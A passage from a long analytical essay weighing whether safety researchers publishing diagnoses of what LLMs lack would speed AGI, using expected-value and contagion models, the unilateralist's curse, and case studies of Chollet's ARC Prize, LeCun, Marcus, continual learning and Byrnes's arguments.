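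The average also combines a large chance of no effect with a small chance of a large one. With p and q both at 5%, the post has a 399 in 400 chance of changing nothing and a 1 in 400 chance of making AGI arrive a year early. If Byrnes is right that the brain-like approach could go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in 30 person-years or less, a correct insight might save more than a year, and D should be larger. If D is five years, the average is 4.6 days, but the chance of any effect is still 1 in 400.

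Detail lowers p while the details are guesses, but building the method and showing that it works removes much of the doubt and makes other people far more likely to act. If p and q are both 50% for a working method and D is one year, the expected acceleration is 91 days, a hundred times the figure for the untested detailed claim. On these numbers, moving from an untested remedy (level 4) to a tested one (level 5) increases the expected acceleration far more than any step between the levels of pure diagnosis.

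People who work out detailed theories of intelligence tend to believe them, so a confident author will overestimate p. This can make her too reluctant to publish. If she puts p at 80% for the untested claim when 5% would be fairer, she will expect 14.6 days of acceleration instead of 0.9.

### When small nudges add up

One argument is that each good post moves a problem slightly up an engineer's list of priorities. This implies a different model, in which earlier statements help later ones. Defenders of the argument on LessWrong suggest that if people who discuss AI on Twitter settle on one problem, such as "agency" or "continual learning", as the main reason LLMs aren't taking off yet, the companies might turn their limited attention to it. This influence should tend to favour true diagnoses, since it is easier to argue well for them, although fashion can bias it.

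This would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. To see how it affects m, take the extreme case of a researcher who ignores a diagnosis the first nine times she meets it and acts on it the tenth. One more post changes what she does only if she has already met the diagnosis exactly nine times. If she has met it fewer times, she will ignore the post, and if she has met it more, she has already acted.

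Nobody knows exactly how often she has met the diagnosis, but suppose her exposures come at random, so that the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for chance events that happen at a steady average rate. Keeping p at 20% and D at six months gives:

| Average number of earlier exposures | Chance of exactly nine | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 10 minutes |
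| 5 | 3.6% | 1.3 days |
| 9 | 13% | 4.8 days |
| 15 | 3.2% | 1.2 days |
| 20 | 0.3% | 2.5 hours |

Here, other people's statements can make the next one stronger, whereas under the substitutes model they can only make it weaker. As the average rises from two to nine, the effect of one more post grows about 700-fold, and at nine it exceeds the 3.7-day effect of a brand-new claim. In that range, "LeCun already said it" could be a reason for more caution. Once the average passes nine, more publicity is again a reason for less caution.

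The 4.8-day estimate depends on unusually favorable assumptions, though. It assumes that the researcher's threshold is exactly ten, that she never forgets an exposure and that she can redirect a whole team. If her threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to twenty, each exposure up to the twentieth adds five percentage points to the chance that she has acted. One more post is then worth about 1.8 days while her count is below twenty, and nothing afterwards. This may be closer to what people mean by a nudge. If the threshold is a hundred, even an average of exactly 99 exposures gives only a 4% chance that the next one is decisive.

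An AI researcher in 2026 has surely encountered the bare claim that LLMs are not enough more than ten times, and probably more than a hundred. Either she has already acted on it or her threshold for acting on it is very high. The accumulation model gives more reason to worry about a diagnosis that people have only recently begun to repeat.

One more statement is more worrying still if people pass ideas on. Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, modelled a population in which each person meets one other person at random in each time step. If the other person is "infected", which can stand for holding an idea, the first person may receive a dose. People become infected when their doses over a fixed number of recent steps add up to their personal threshold. In some versions of the model, an idea needs a critical mass to spread. In one numerical example,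 a contagion that started with 17.4% of the population died out, while one that started with 17.5% went on to infect 90%. One more post could matter enormously near such a tipping point, but it would do very little far from one. Nobody knows whether opinion among AI developers has a tipping point, let alone how close it is.

### Telling the two models apart

The two models lead to such different advice that it would be useful to know which is closer to the truth. Testing them would require a record of when each developer encountered a diagnosis and when, if ever, they acted on it. For each k, one could then take the developers who had encountered it k times without acting and measure the share who acted before encountering it again. As k rises, that share stays the same if exposures work independently and goes up if they accumulate. A falling share would suggest that the easily persuaded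 developers had already acted and only the stubborn ones were left.

*Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions* (2014) used curves of this kind to study how social media users pick up hashtags and other conventions. An exposure had much less effect on users who were receiving many other messages. AI researchers, who face a constant stream of papers and posts, are probably overloaded in the same way, which would lower m in either model.

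Dodds and Watts offer a simpler test, which compares the chance of adopting an idea after one exposure with the chance after two. If the chance after one is at least half the chance after two, treating exposures as independent predicts the overall pattern well enough. For example, if 5% of developers act after one exposure and 9.75% after two, the second exposure worked about as well as the first. If 1% act after one and 8% after two, the second exposure did far more, and treating the exposures as independent would give a badly wrong prediction.

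People also have to remember earlier exposures for the effect to build up, as *A generalized model of social and biological contagion* (2017) points out. A reader who has forgotten last year's posts starts again from zero, so ten arguments in one month might have more effect than ten spread over a decade.

The closest evidence about scientists comes from *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023), which covered twenty topics in physics, computer science, and biology and medicine. The study tracked scholars who had never published on a topic and compared how often they took it up in the following years, according to how many of their past coauthors had published on it. The chance rose sharply between no such coauthors and one, and most of the remaining increase came with the next few.

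Venturini and colleagues also compared their results with what they would expect if every contact had the same independent effect. In most topics, people with more contacts switched more often than this baseline predicted, which suggests that contacts reinforce one another, even though the results described so far look like diminishing returns. Fluid dynamics and statistical physics fell below the baseline, and in three other topics, including parallel computing, the difference was not statistically significant.

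These results partly support both models. The first contact has a large effect, and every developer has already had a first contact with the idea that LLMs are limited, which suggests that one more statement would add little. The reinforcement means that later contacts still have an effect, and a larger one than the independent model predicts. However, the contacts here were co-authored papers, which take months of conversation, whereas a post takes ten minutes to read. Venturini and colleagues also found that contacts with highly productive authors led to more switching, so a post by an unknown safety researcher should have less effect than a talk by LeCun.

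They also warned that their study was observational. Scholars with many collaborators in a field may already share its interests and would have moved into it anyway. The same problem would undermine most studies of AI developers. When a new test exposes a weakness in LLMs, skeptics write about it and engineers start fixing it in the same month, though the engineers may never have read the skeptics. A randomised trial like the one on Wikipedia would avoid this problem, but a researcher worried about speeding up AGI could not reasonably publish a random half of her best ideas to measure the effect.

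### When many people hold the same idea

If other people have had the same idea as the researcher, each decides whether to publish it, and the idea gets out as soon as one of them does. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes a bad disclosure more likely than if one person were deciding alone, even when everyone means well.

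In their model, an action has a true value that nobody knows. Each person estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose publishing is harmful, with a true value of −1, and errors are typically about 1 in size. A single person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing is good. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. The least cautious person therefore decides for everybody, and is usually the one who most underestimates the harm.

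The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in this position in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction and guessed correctly that scientists elsewhere were finding the same thing. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

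Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person act only if their estimate is more than barely positive. On the same scale, the threshold should be 0.54 with two people and 1 with four, assuming that good and bad actions are equally common. One person's decision to publish changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided against it, so she should ask what she would believe if she knew that all of them had considered publishing and held back.

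The unilateralist's curse matters very little for claims that LeCun, Marcus and Chollet have already made. It concerns whether an idea becomes public, and these claims are already public. A safety researcher who stays silent about them can prevent only the marginal effect of one more statement.

Her silence keeps an unpublished idea secret only if everyone else who has it also stays silent. If five others have the idea and each has a 16% chance of publishing, the chance that all five keep quiet is 42%. That reduces the 3.7 days for a new and specific claim to 1.5. With twenty others, it drops to less than three hours. This assumes that the others publish at about the same time as she would. If they would take another two years, her silence delays publication by up to two years.

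She also can't be sure why nobody else has published. Others may have thought the idea too dangerous, in which case she should take their caution seriously. They may have tested it and found it wrong, which lowers p. Or nobody else may have had it, so there is no group whose judgement she could learn from. Asking around would help her find out, but Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing information can itself be the act in dispute.

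The model fits the public skeptics badly because it assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts. LeCun is trying to build more capable machines, and he published his design because he wanted people to use it, not because he had underestimated the harm of reaching AGI sooner. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, said that the argument fails when people have different values, but thought it applied better within effective altruism, whose members have similar ideas of the common good. Safety researchers also have broadly similar aims, so the curse applies more to what they say publicly than to what LeCun does.

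The mismatch complicates one of the remedies. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person who cannot consult the others should imagine a majority vote among everyone able to take the action, and abide by the result. Most people able to publish a diagnosis of LLMs are ordinary AI researchers, who would vote to publish. A vote among safety researchers, or among everyone whose life AGI would affect, might go the other way. Whether the remedy favors publishing therefore depends on who gets a vote, which Bostrom and colleagues discuss but don't settle.

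They also concede that history gives the rule mixed support, since lone dissenters have often been right when most of their contemporaries were hostile. The LessWrong post goes further, arguing that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the downsides, and that anyone who wants others to hold back should point to a specific harm. It is fair to ask the same of a researcher who keeps quiet about LLMs, who could answer with an estimate like the ones above.

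Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society often protects itself against such mistakes. For example, a chemist should share a promising malaria drug despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He would worry more about small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thinks future AI involves all three. A diagnosis of LLMs lacks the safeguard that drug trials provide, because developers will test whether the idea works, and a successful test would speed up the use of a dangerous idea.

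The right decision for a whole community can also differ from the right decision for one person. Suppose that twenty people have spoken and a hundred safety researchers are each considering one more equivalent statement. In the substitutes model, a single statement has at most a 1.8% chance of making the difference, but the hundred together have up to a 58% chance. With p at 20% and D at six months, that is an acceleration of up to about three weeks. If public skeptics will add another hundred statements whatever the researchers do, the researchers' maximum chance of making the difference falls to 22%, and the maximum acceleration falls to about eight days.

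## Have AI developers acted on the published diagnoses?

How much one more post matters depends on whether developers act on such posts. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet have spent years telling developers what LLMs lack, so if published diagnoses have much influence, some of it should show in what the companies did next.

A skeptic and an engineer may both be reacting to the same problem, such as a chatbot that loses track of what it was told, without one having influenced the other. Showing that a diagnosis influenced a piece of work requires that the diagnosis came first, that the people who did the work cite it, and that no shared cause explains both. AI companies seldom say why they chose a project, so a missing citation is only weak evidence against influence. If the work came before the diagnosis, that is much stronger evidence.

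### Chollet: a test that everyone took

Chollet has the best claim to have prompted action, because he offered money as well as arguments. With the entrepreneur Mike Knoop he founded ARC Prize, which pays people to solve his puzzles and publish their methods. ARC Prize (2025) listed awards totalling $137,500 for that year's contest on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original puzzles, and a further grand prize went unclaimed. The contest attracted 1,455 teams and 90 papers, up from 47 papers the year before, and all the winning code is public. For the next contest, ARC Prize (2026) put up $2 million and listed "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among its goals. The prize therefore works against any researcher who keeps quiet to avoid hastening AGI.

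The contest entries pass the test easily. Nobody would have written a solver for these puzzles if Chollet hadn't devised them, and many of the papers have ARC in their titles. Some are also the kind of small, open research that worries Byrnes. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains on one puzzle at a time. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single gaming graphics card and solved 20% of the original evaluation puzzles.

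In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI also published ARC scores for their models. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions, rose even faster. They depend partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information the model can keep between moves.

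| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | With OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (corrected figure) | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

These percentages compare the AI's number of moves with a human's and are not the share of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as the human's number of moves divided by the AI's, squared and capped at 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs 20 moves where that player needed 10 gets 25%. An AI that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human would score about 63%, roughly what Astra got on the standard harness.

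In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor had become the first model to reach 100%, while users were complaining about its faults. That score is only 0.1 points above what Astra had scored with OpenAI's settings, but it would be a much bigger advance on the standard harness.

Some of the progress appears to have come from training on material like the test. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material but could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose.

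Opus 5 raises a similar suspicion. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and hasn't explained its sudden gain on that benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning tried the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where it improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game built from common mechanics, but worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't establish what data Anthropic used.

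In 2019 Chollet complained that developers use data to give models skill and then mistake that skill for intelligence. If the companies did train for his test, he influenced them, but hardly in the way he intended. They may have responded to his complaint by using data to give models skill at the test.

### Did Chollet's remedy solve Chollet's puzzles?

His remedy was a search through short programs, with a neural network suggesting which ones to try. Some of the 2025 prize-winners did almost exactly this. Eric Pang's system generated candidate programs in Python, checked them against the example grids, revised them and built a library of reusable parts. The company Poetiq ran Gemini 3 Pro in a similar loop, which raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

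But the scores above 90% came from commercial LLMs that reason at length before answering. Chollet and colleagues argue that such reasoning is a kind of program, written in ordinary language, which the model keeps refining. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more thorough Deep Think version used 138,000. If they are right, the remedy worked inside the LLM. However, almost any step-by-step thinking would then count as a program, and it is hard to imagine a success that wouldn't have vindicated Chollet. His original sketch was much more specific, with an explicit programming language and a requirement to run every candidate program on the examples.

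*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. Chollet had thought that somebody would need to create a language for expressing solutions, and that this was critical to progress, but Astra made up its own as it played.

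Chollet was at least partly right about what a solver would have to do, but wrong if he thought LLMs could not be extended to do it. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. He can still reply that the formula counts only moves in the game, not the model's thinking or the huge amount of text it learned from. His definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account, and by that standard Astra may still be a very inefficient learner. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that closing the remaining accuracy gap on the older puzzles was mostly a matter of engineering, while closing the efficiency gap needed new ideas. Their statement about efficiency identifies a gap but gives engineers little guidance on how to close it.

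### LeCun: a company of his own

LeCun acted on his own diagnosis by leaving Meta around the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is building AI around world models. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised about $1 billion. His years of public argument probably helped him raise the money, which shows that investors took him seriously but not that he persuaded a rival developer. The robot-arm trials of V-JEPA 2 are evidence for his design, but they date from his time at Meta and aren't results of the new company.

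Other developers are working on world models, but most of this work either predates LeCun's design or differs from it. DeepMind built MuZero, a program that learned its own model of each game and planned with it, in 2019, three years before LeCun published his design. DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos came later, but they generate video, which LeCun considers a waste of effort because the network has to predict details as small as individual leaves. Their developers agree with him that AI needs a model of the world but don't follow his approach to building one. His influence is clear only among the researchers who build JEPAs, which are named after his design.

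Astra's games also complicate LeCun's diagnosis. ARC Prize said the model built "compact symbolic world models", so an LLM can apparently work out the rules of a small world and use them to plan. But a turn-based game on a grid is much easier to describe in words than a kitchen full of cups, and LeCun's strongest complaint about LLMs concerned video.

### Marcus: vindication without influence

Marcus has argued that the industry is proving him right without admitting it. Modern LLMs write and run code to do sums they would otherwise get wrong, and developers pair them with formal provers, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. Code has variables in exactly the sense Marcus meant, so an LLM that uses it is a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic system, which is what he recommended.

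As a claim about what works, this has a good deal of support. ARC Prize (2026) awarded top place in its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to a small open LLM that plays the games by writing and running Python. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network that got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won with 24.03%, but on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the improvement is approximate.

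The developers themselves give other reasons. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits better memory for the gain. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, although it also noticed the model translating tasks into algebraic notation, which might fit Marcus's view. Skeptics and developers could also see the same obvious weakness. LLMs are unreliable at long multiplication, which every computer can do perfectly, so an engineer could think of connecting the two without reading *The Algebraic Mind*. Provers are attractive for a different practical reason: they check proofs automatically, so developers can use them to reward a model during training. Chollet and colleagues observe that AI reasoning works best where something can check the answer.

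Marcus could be entirely right about hybrids without having sped up their development, because developers had their own reasons for building them. A safety researcher who publishes a correct diagnosis may also have no effect on how soon developers act.

### Continual learning: which came first?

Continual learning seems to be the clearest case of a published diagnosis that influenced AI developers. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a popular post that called its absence from LLMs a "huge huge problem". According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later went on Patel's podcast and agreed with him. Google published a method called Nested Learning in November, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted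 that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026.

But Google had published Titans, the forerunner of Nested Learning, at the end of December 2024, five months before Patel's post. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains how Titans works. Most of the model stays frozen during use, as in an ordinary LLM, but a small additional network keeps learning. When a passage is unexpected given what the small network has stored, the system slightly adjusts that network's weights to store the new information and gradually weakens older memories. Before the main model reads the next passage, the system retrieves anything relevant from the small network and places it in front of the text.

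Nested Learning extends this by updating different parts of the model at different speeds. The faster parts pick up new information, while the slower ones preserve what the model already knows. In one experiment, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material, from text supplied during use. A standard model lost its Manchu after learning Kalamang, while a version with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it.

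The same researchers wrote both papers, so Patel's post cannot have started their work. By then, researchers had known for decades that new learning overwrites old. Bing Liu, who wrote the textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that even the idea in Nested Learning "was already around" and that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that what he had described would be enough.

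Patel may still have drawn more attention to the problem, which can bring in money and people. In November 2026, Clark reported in *Import AI 482* that the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin had raised $110 million for Noeri, a start-up that promises AI that keeps learning after release. The company says its method grew out of its own research, including work on learning at test time and on models that teach themselves. That doesn't explain why investors were willing to pay for it in 2026. A year and a half of talk about continual learning might have helped persuade them, as might a year and a half of using AI agents that forget everything, and nobody can separate the two influences by looking at dates.

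The companies also have a way to work around models' inability to learn continually without fixing its cause. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that a model finish each task by writing short notes for every later session, along with longer documents it can look up when needed. A developer could train this skill by giving the notes to a fresh copy of the model, measuring how well the copy does on similar and different tasks, and penalizing notes that are too long. With room for 500,000 tokens of notes, a model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each would run out of space after 50 days. By then the company might have released a better model that could compress the notes.

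The results on ARC-AGI-3 show how far better memory can go without any change to the weights. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two settings that OpenAI switched on: one keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material instead of cutting it off. They raised the score from 7.8% to 38.3%. (OpenAI's own title says "tripled", so it presumably started from a different baseline.)

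Astra's figures are more informative. On the standard harness, it scored 38.6% with a medium amount of reasoning and 62.7% with the maximum. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%, so the extra reasoning made almost no difference. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as a reason to discount the higher score. That would be fair if OpenAI had built the settings for this test, because a high score with that kind of help proves little. Opus 4.6, for example, once scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But Chollet himself accepts settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test, provided the company reports them and the cost.

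Memory was limiting the models in these games, as the skeptics would have expected, and OpenAI eased that limit without continual learning in the strict sense. A detailed account of why frozen weights are a problem would have done little to help the people who made this improvement, though it might matter much more for a job that takes a year to learn.

### Scaling first, new ideas later

Scott Alexander has a general explanation for why companies would ignore the skeptics. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that companies won't risk a new approach while making LLMs bigger still works. If that stops working, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have "lying around", after which progress will continue.

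He also doubts that needing a new approach would delay AGI very much. He estimates the wait for one with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable breakthrough came a years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is a/(a + t). The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the 25% point is a little over five years away. The rule isn't based on anything specific to AI, so it is a very rough guide, but it does show that AGI need not be far off even if LLMs are not enough to reach it.

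Retrieval lets a model look things up in an external store of documents. Its history fits Alexander's account better than the opposing claim that public discussion steers companies' limited attention and so gets engineers assigned to a diagnosis. Meta researchers introduced a version of retrieval for LLMs in 2020. According to Transformer, it mostly interested academics at the time because companies were busy building bigger models, and now everybody uses it. Chain-of-thought reasoning also began as a trick that users added before developers built it into the models.

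Titans and Nested Learning show that Alexander's account is too strong in one respect, since Google was exploring alternatives to the standard LLM while scaling was still producing gains. However, the largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model, built with Nested Learning, had 1.3 billion, both tiny by the standards of commercial LLMs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned that Titans might go into a future Gemini. A big company can afford to have a few researchers try almost anything, but Alexander thinks it won't risk its main product on the result.

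Both sides can therefore be right about different decisions. Talk can persuade a company to report a new test score, add a memory feature or fund a small team. These changes cost little and leave the LLM in place. There is much less evidence that talk persuades companies to abandon LLMs for something else, which is the outcome a safety-motivated skeptic mainly fears.

If Alexander is right, a post about the limits of LLMs does little harm today but adds to the published work that companies will search when scaling stalls. By then, the stall would have shown them that LLMs lack something, far more convincingly than any essay could, so a diagnosis alone would add nothing. A remedy could save them time, but if they would find the right proposal in the published work within a few months anyway, pointing it out in advance can save only those months. The danger is greater if the right proposal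 hasn't been published and the author is the only person who could publish it.

### Does it matter who says it?

Some safety researchers think people dismiss Marcus too readily. One complained on LessWrong that smugness towards him had made the discussion less honest, because when somebody raises a problem with LLMs, others reply that skeptics have been wrong before instead of examining the problem. If developers react in the same way, they may have ignored a correct diagnosis because they disliked Marcus. The same words from an author they trust more could then lead them to act when Marcus's did not.

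Continual learning offers a rough comparison. Long before Patel wrote his post, Marcus was warning that new learning overwrites old learning, but the leaders of AI companies were not eager to discuss it with him. Patel, who is friendly with the industry and interviews its leaders, had them discussing it within months. His timing was also better. In 2020 language models struggled even to keep track of how many frogs were on a log, so their inability to learn a job over six months was not their most obvious limitation. It became more noticeable by 2025, when people were trying to use them as employees.

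Chollet's example suggests another explanation for Marcus's lack of success. Developers who disagreed with Chollet could still run his test and advertise the score. When a critique comes without a test, developers have to accept its argument before they act on it.

A safety researcher may have more credibility than Marcus with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who take part in the same forums as the researcher. The researcher may also seem more believable because he has nothing to sell and would rather AGI came later. Developers might therefore respond differently to his statement than to a similar one they have already rejected. This matters fairly little if he says only that LLMs need better memory, because the companies already agree.

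### When the reader is a machine

People overlook most of what they could read, but an AI research agent doesn't have to. This has led to a new worry that a company could tell its agents to search twenty years of papers and forum posts for neglected ideas and test the promising ones. A post that three people read in 2023 would then be as easy to find as a talk by LeCun, and the author's reputation might matter less.

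The agents may not even have to search, because developers train LLMs on text from the public web. One commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommended publishing notes and documentation so that each new generation of models learns from them and becomes more useful to the person who wrote them. Models would also learn from a published diagnosis, whether or not its author wanted them to, perhaps a year after it was posted.

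Agents can already do some of the testing. Clark describes FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks in which an agent gets between $10 and $200 to spend on data and computing, then chooses a design, trains a model and submits it. In 28% of the runs, agents added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a new one from scratch. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 45.4 points with $10 and 58.8 points with $200, while a human researcher raised it by 56 and 66.1 points, respectively. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

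One reply is that agents good enough to test every old idea could also come up with those ideas themselves. They know the literature, can see where current models fail, and can run more experiments than any forum poster. A human diagnosis would then only give the agents an idea they could have had without it.

Whether this is reassuring depends on what LLMs are bad at. Several skeptics on LessWrong argue that AI-generated mathematics has so far lacked new concepts, because experts can follow it at once without learning a new way of thinking. If so, LLM agents may be much better at testing and combining ideas than at inventing them, and an original idea in an old post could be what they need. The people most convinced that LLMs are limited therefore have the most reason to worry about LLMs reading their posts. One of those skeptics nevertheless expects that LLMs could eventually make a leap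 as big as the one from older recurrent networks to the transformer. FrontierML can't settle whether LLMs can invent new ideas, since an agent can train a new network for a known kind of task without a new idea about intelligence.

A researcher could partly test whether her idea is rare by asking a current model, without hints, what LLMs lack and how to fix it. If her idea is among the first few answers, staying silent withholds very little. If it never appears, she has some evidence that it is rare, though next year's model may suggest it.

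## Do safety researchers know anything more specific?

Outsiders can't inspect ideas that researchers keep secret, as Byrnes has found. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, has long kept some of its ideas private, and some people in the field think it is too cautious. Byrnes wrote that he couldn't tell who was right, because he doesn't know the secrets either.

An outsider can still judge the withheld ideas indirectly, from what the same people have published and how well their view of LLMs has predicted events. Byrnes is the natural person to start with because he has published a detailed argument about what LLMs lack and is open about holding more back.

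### Byrnes on learning to learn

In March 2026 Byrnes published an argument about continual learning. He used the term to mean gaining skills and ways of thinking that weren't there at the start, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing board games against itself, and as a person does over a 20-year career. He complained that people who discuss continual learning mostly worry about LLMs losing track of information, and so propose longer context windows or better notes. He wrote that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

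Byrnes thinks developers can't give LLMs this ability by training them to imitate records of something that learns, though LLMs got many of their other abilities by imitation. He uses an old Atari game to explain why.

A deep Q network is a program from 2013 that learns Atari games by trial and error. It begins by playing Breakout more or less at random, keeps adjusting its weights to favour moves that lead to higher scores, and eventually plays well. Suppose we train a transformer to predict every move the network made while learning, then freeze the transformer's weights, as developers do with an LLM, and let it carry on playing by predicting its own next move. Over the next ten million moves, the original network would keep improving until it was doing things that appear nowhere in the transformer's training data, but Byrnes says the transformer would not.

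His reason is that a transformer can choose only among the things it can do in a forward pass, a single trip of the signals through its layers. (An LLM makes one for each token it writes.) An ideal imitator with infinite computing power could consider every possible program, work out that a deep Q network had produced the record, and run one. A transformer with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in a different network. One commenter estimated that a transformer can imitate about as many steps of this kind of learning as it has layers, however long its context window, so a hundred layers would give it roughly a hundred steps.

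Byrnes accepts that LLMs learn something from their context and can imitate a few steps of learning. He also accepts that future LLMs might match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Dario Amodei's phrase) for about a minute, since people can't develop many new concepts in a minute either. But if a group of people and a group of LLMs were each sealed off for a hundred years, he would expect only the people to develop new sciences. Amodei, however, has mused that longer context windows might be enough.

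Some published experiments appear to contradict Byrnes. Starting with "algorithm distillation" in 2022, researchers have trained transformers on another program's learning history and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes thinks they are confusing learning how to learn with picking up what the other program had already learned. If you watch a friend spend an hour working out how to beat the boss in a video game, you may then beat it in five minutes, but you have only learned about that boss. A commenter offered one of these papers as a counterexample and, after a long exchange about a single graph, conceded that it didn't show the transformer scoring higher than the other program had in the training data.

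Byrnes also described an experiment he would want to see, which would cut off the record while the teacher is still improving and check whether the student keeps improving past that point. Another commenter tried something similar on a very small scale, using AI-written code. A recurrent network learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It trained on 50-step records and, by the commenter's account, kept learning up to step 100. That counts against a blanket claim that imitators can't learn to learn. But this method only has to track how often it has tried each machine and what the machine paid, so it never needs a new concept. A recurrent network also carries a memory forward from step to step, which a transformer doesn't do in the same way.

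All of this belongs at level 3 on the scale. Byrnes explains what causes a failure and how to test that explanation, which is more useful to an engineer than a complaint about memory.

### The missing linear algebra

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment to make the point about LLMs in particular. He imagines training one from scratch on data with every trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and has to answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that it would fail.

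Nearly every sentence in such a textbook connects one unfamiliar term to another. To understand "eigenvector", a reader has to know what multiplying by a matrix does, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model has to work through this chain in one forward pass before it can write its first token. It then begins the second pass with the same weights, so it understands the textbook no better than before, and it doesn't understand any notes it has written either.

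A human student is baffled at first too, but her brain changes as she reads, and after some weeks the same sentence makes sense. Byrnes adds that if the student could send her notes back in time to her earlier self, they wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still have to spend the weeks learning.

For illustration, suppose the model has 100 layers, needs 25 of them to grasp each new idea, and must grasp each idea before starting the next. It can then grasp only four ideas in a chain. If eigenvectors are the tenth, it won't grasp them, however many textbooks are in its context window.

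A commenter replied that writing removes this limit. Whatever the model works out in its last layer can influence the token it writes, and that token is then input to the first layer on the next pass. Over 1,000 tokens, a 100-layer model can carry out 100,000 steps in sequence. The model also keeps a cache of the activations it computed for earlier tokens, which later passes can use. The commenter thought this cache could do much the same job as updated weights. For example, if the model writes a good explanation of what a matrix is, the activations stored at the final full stop could hold the concept in a usable form.

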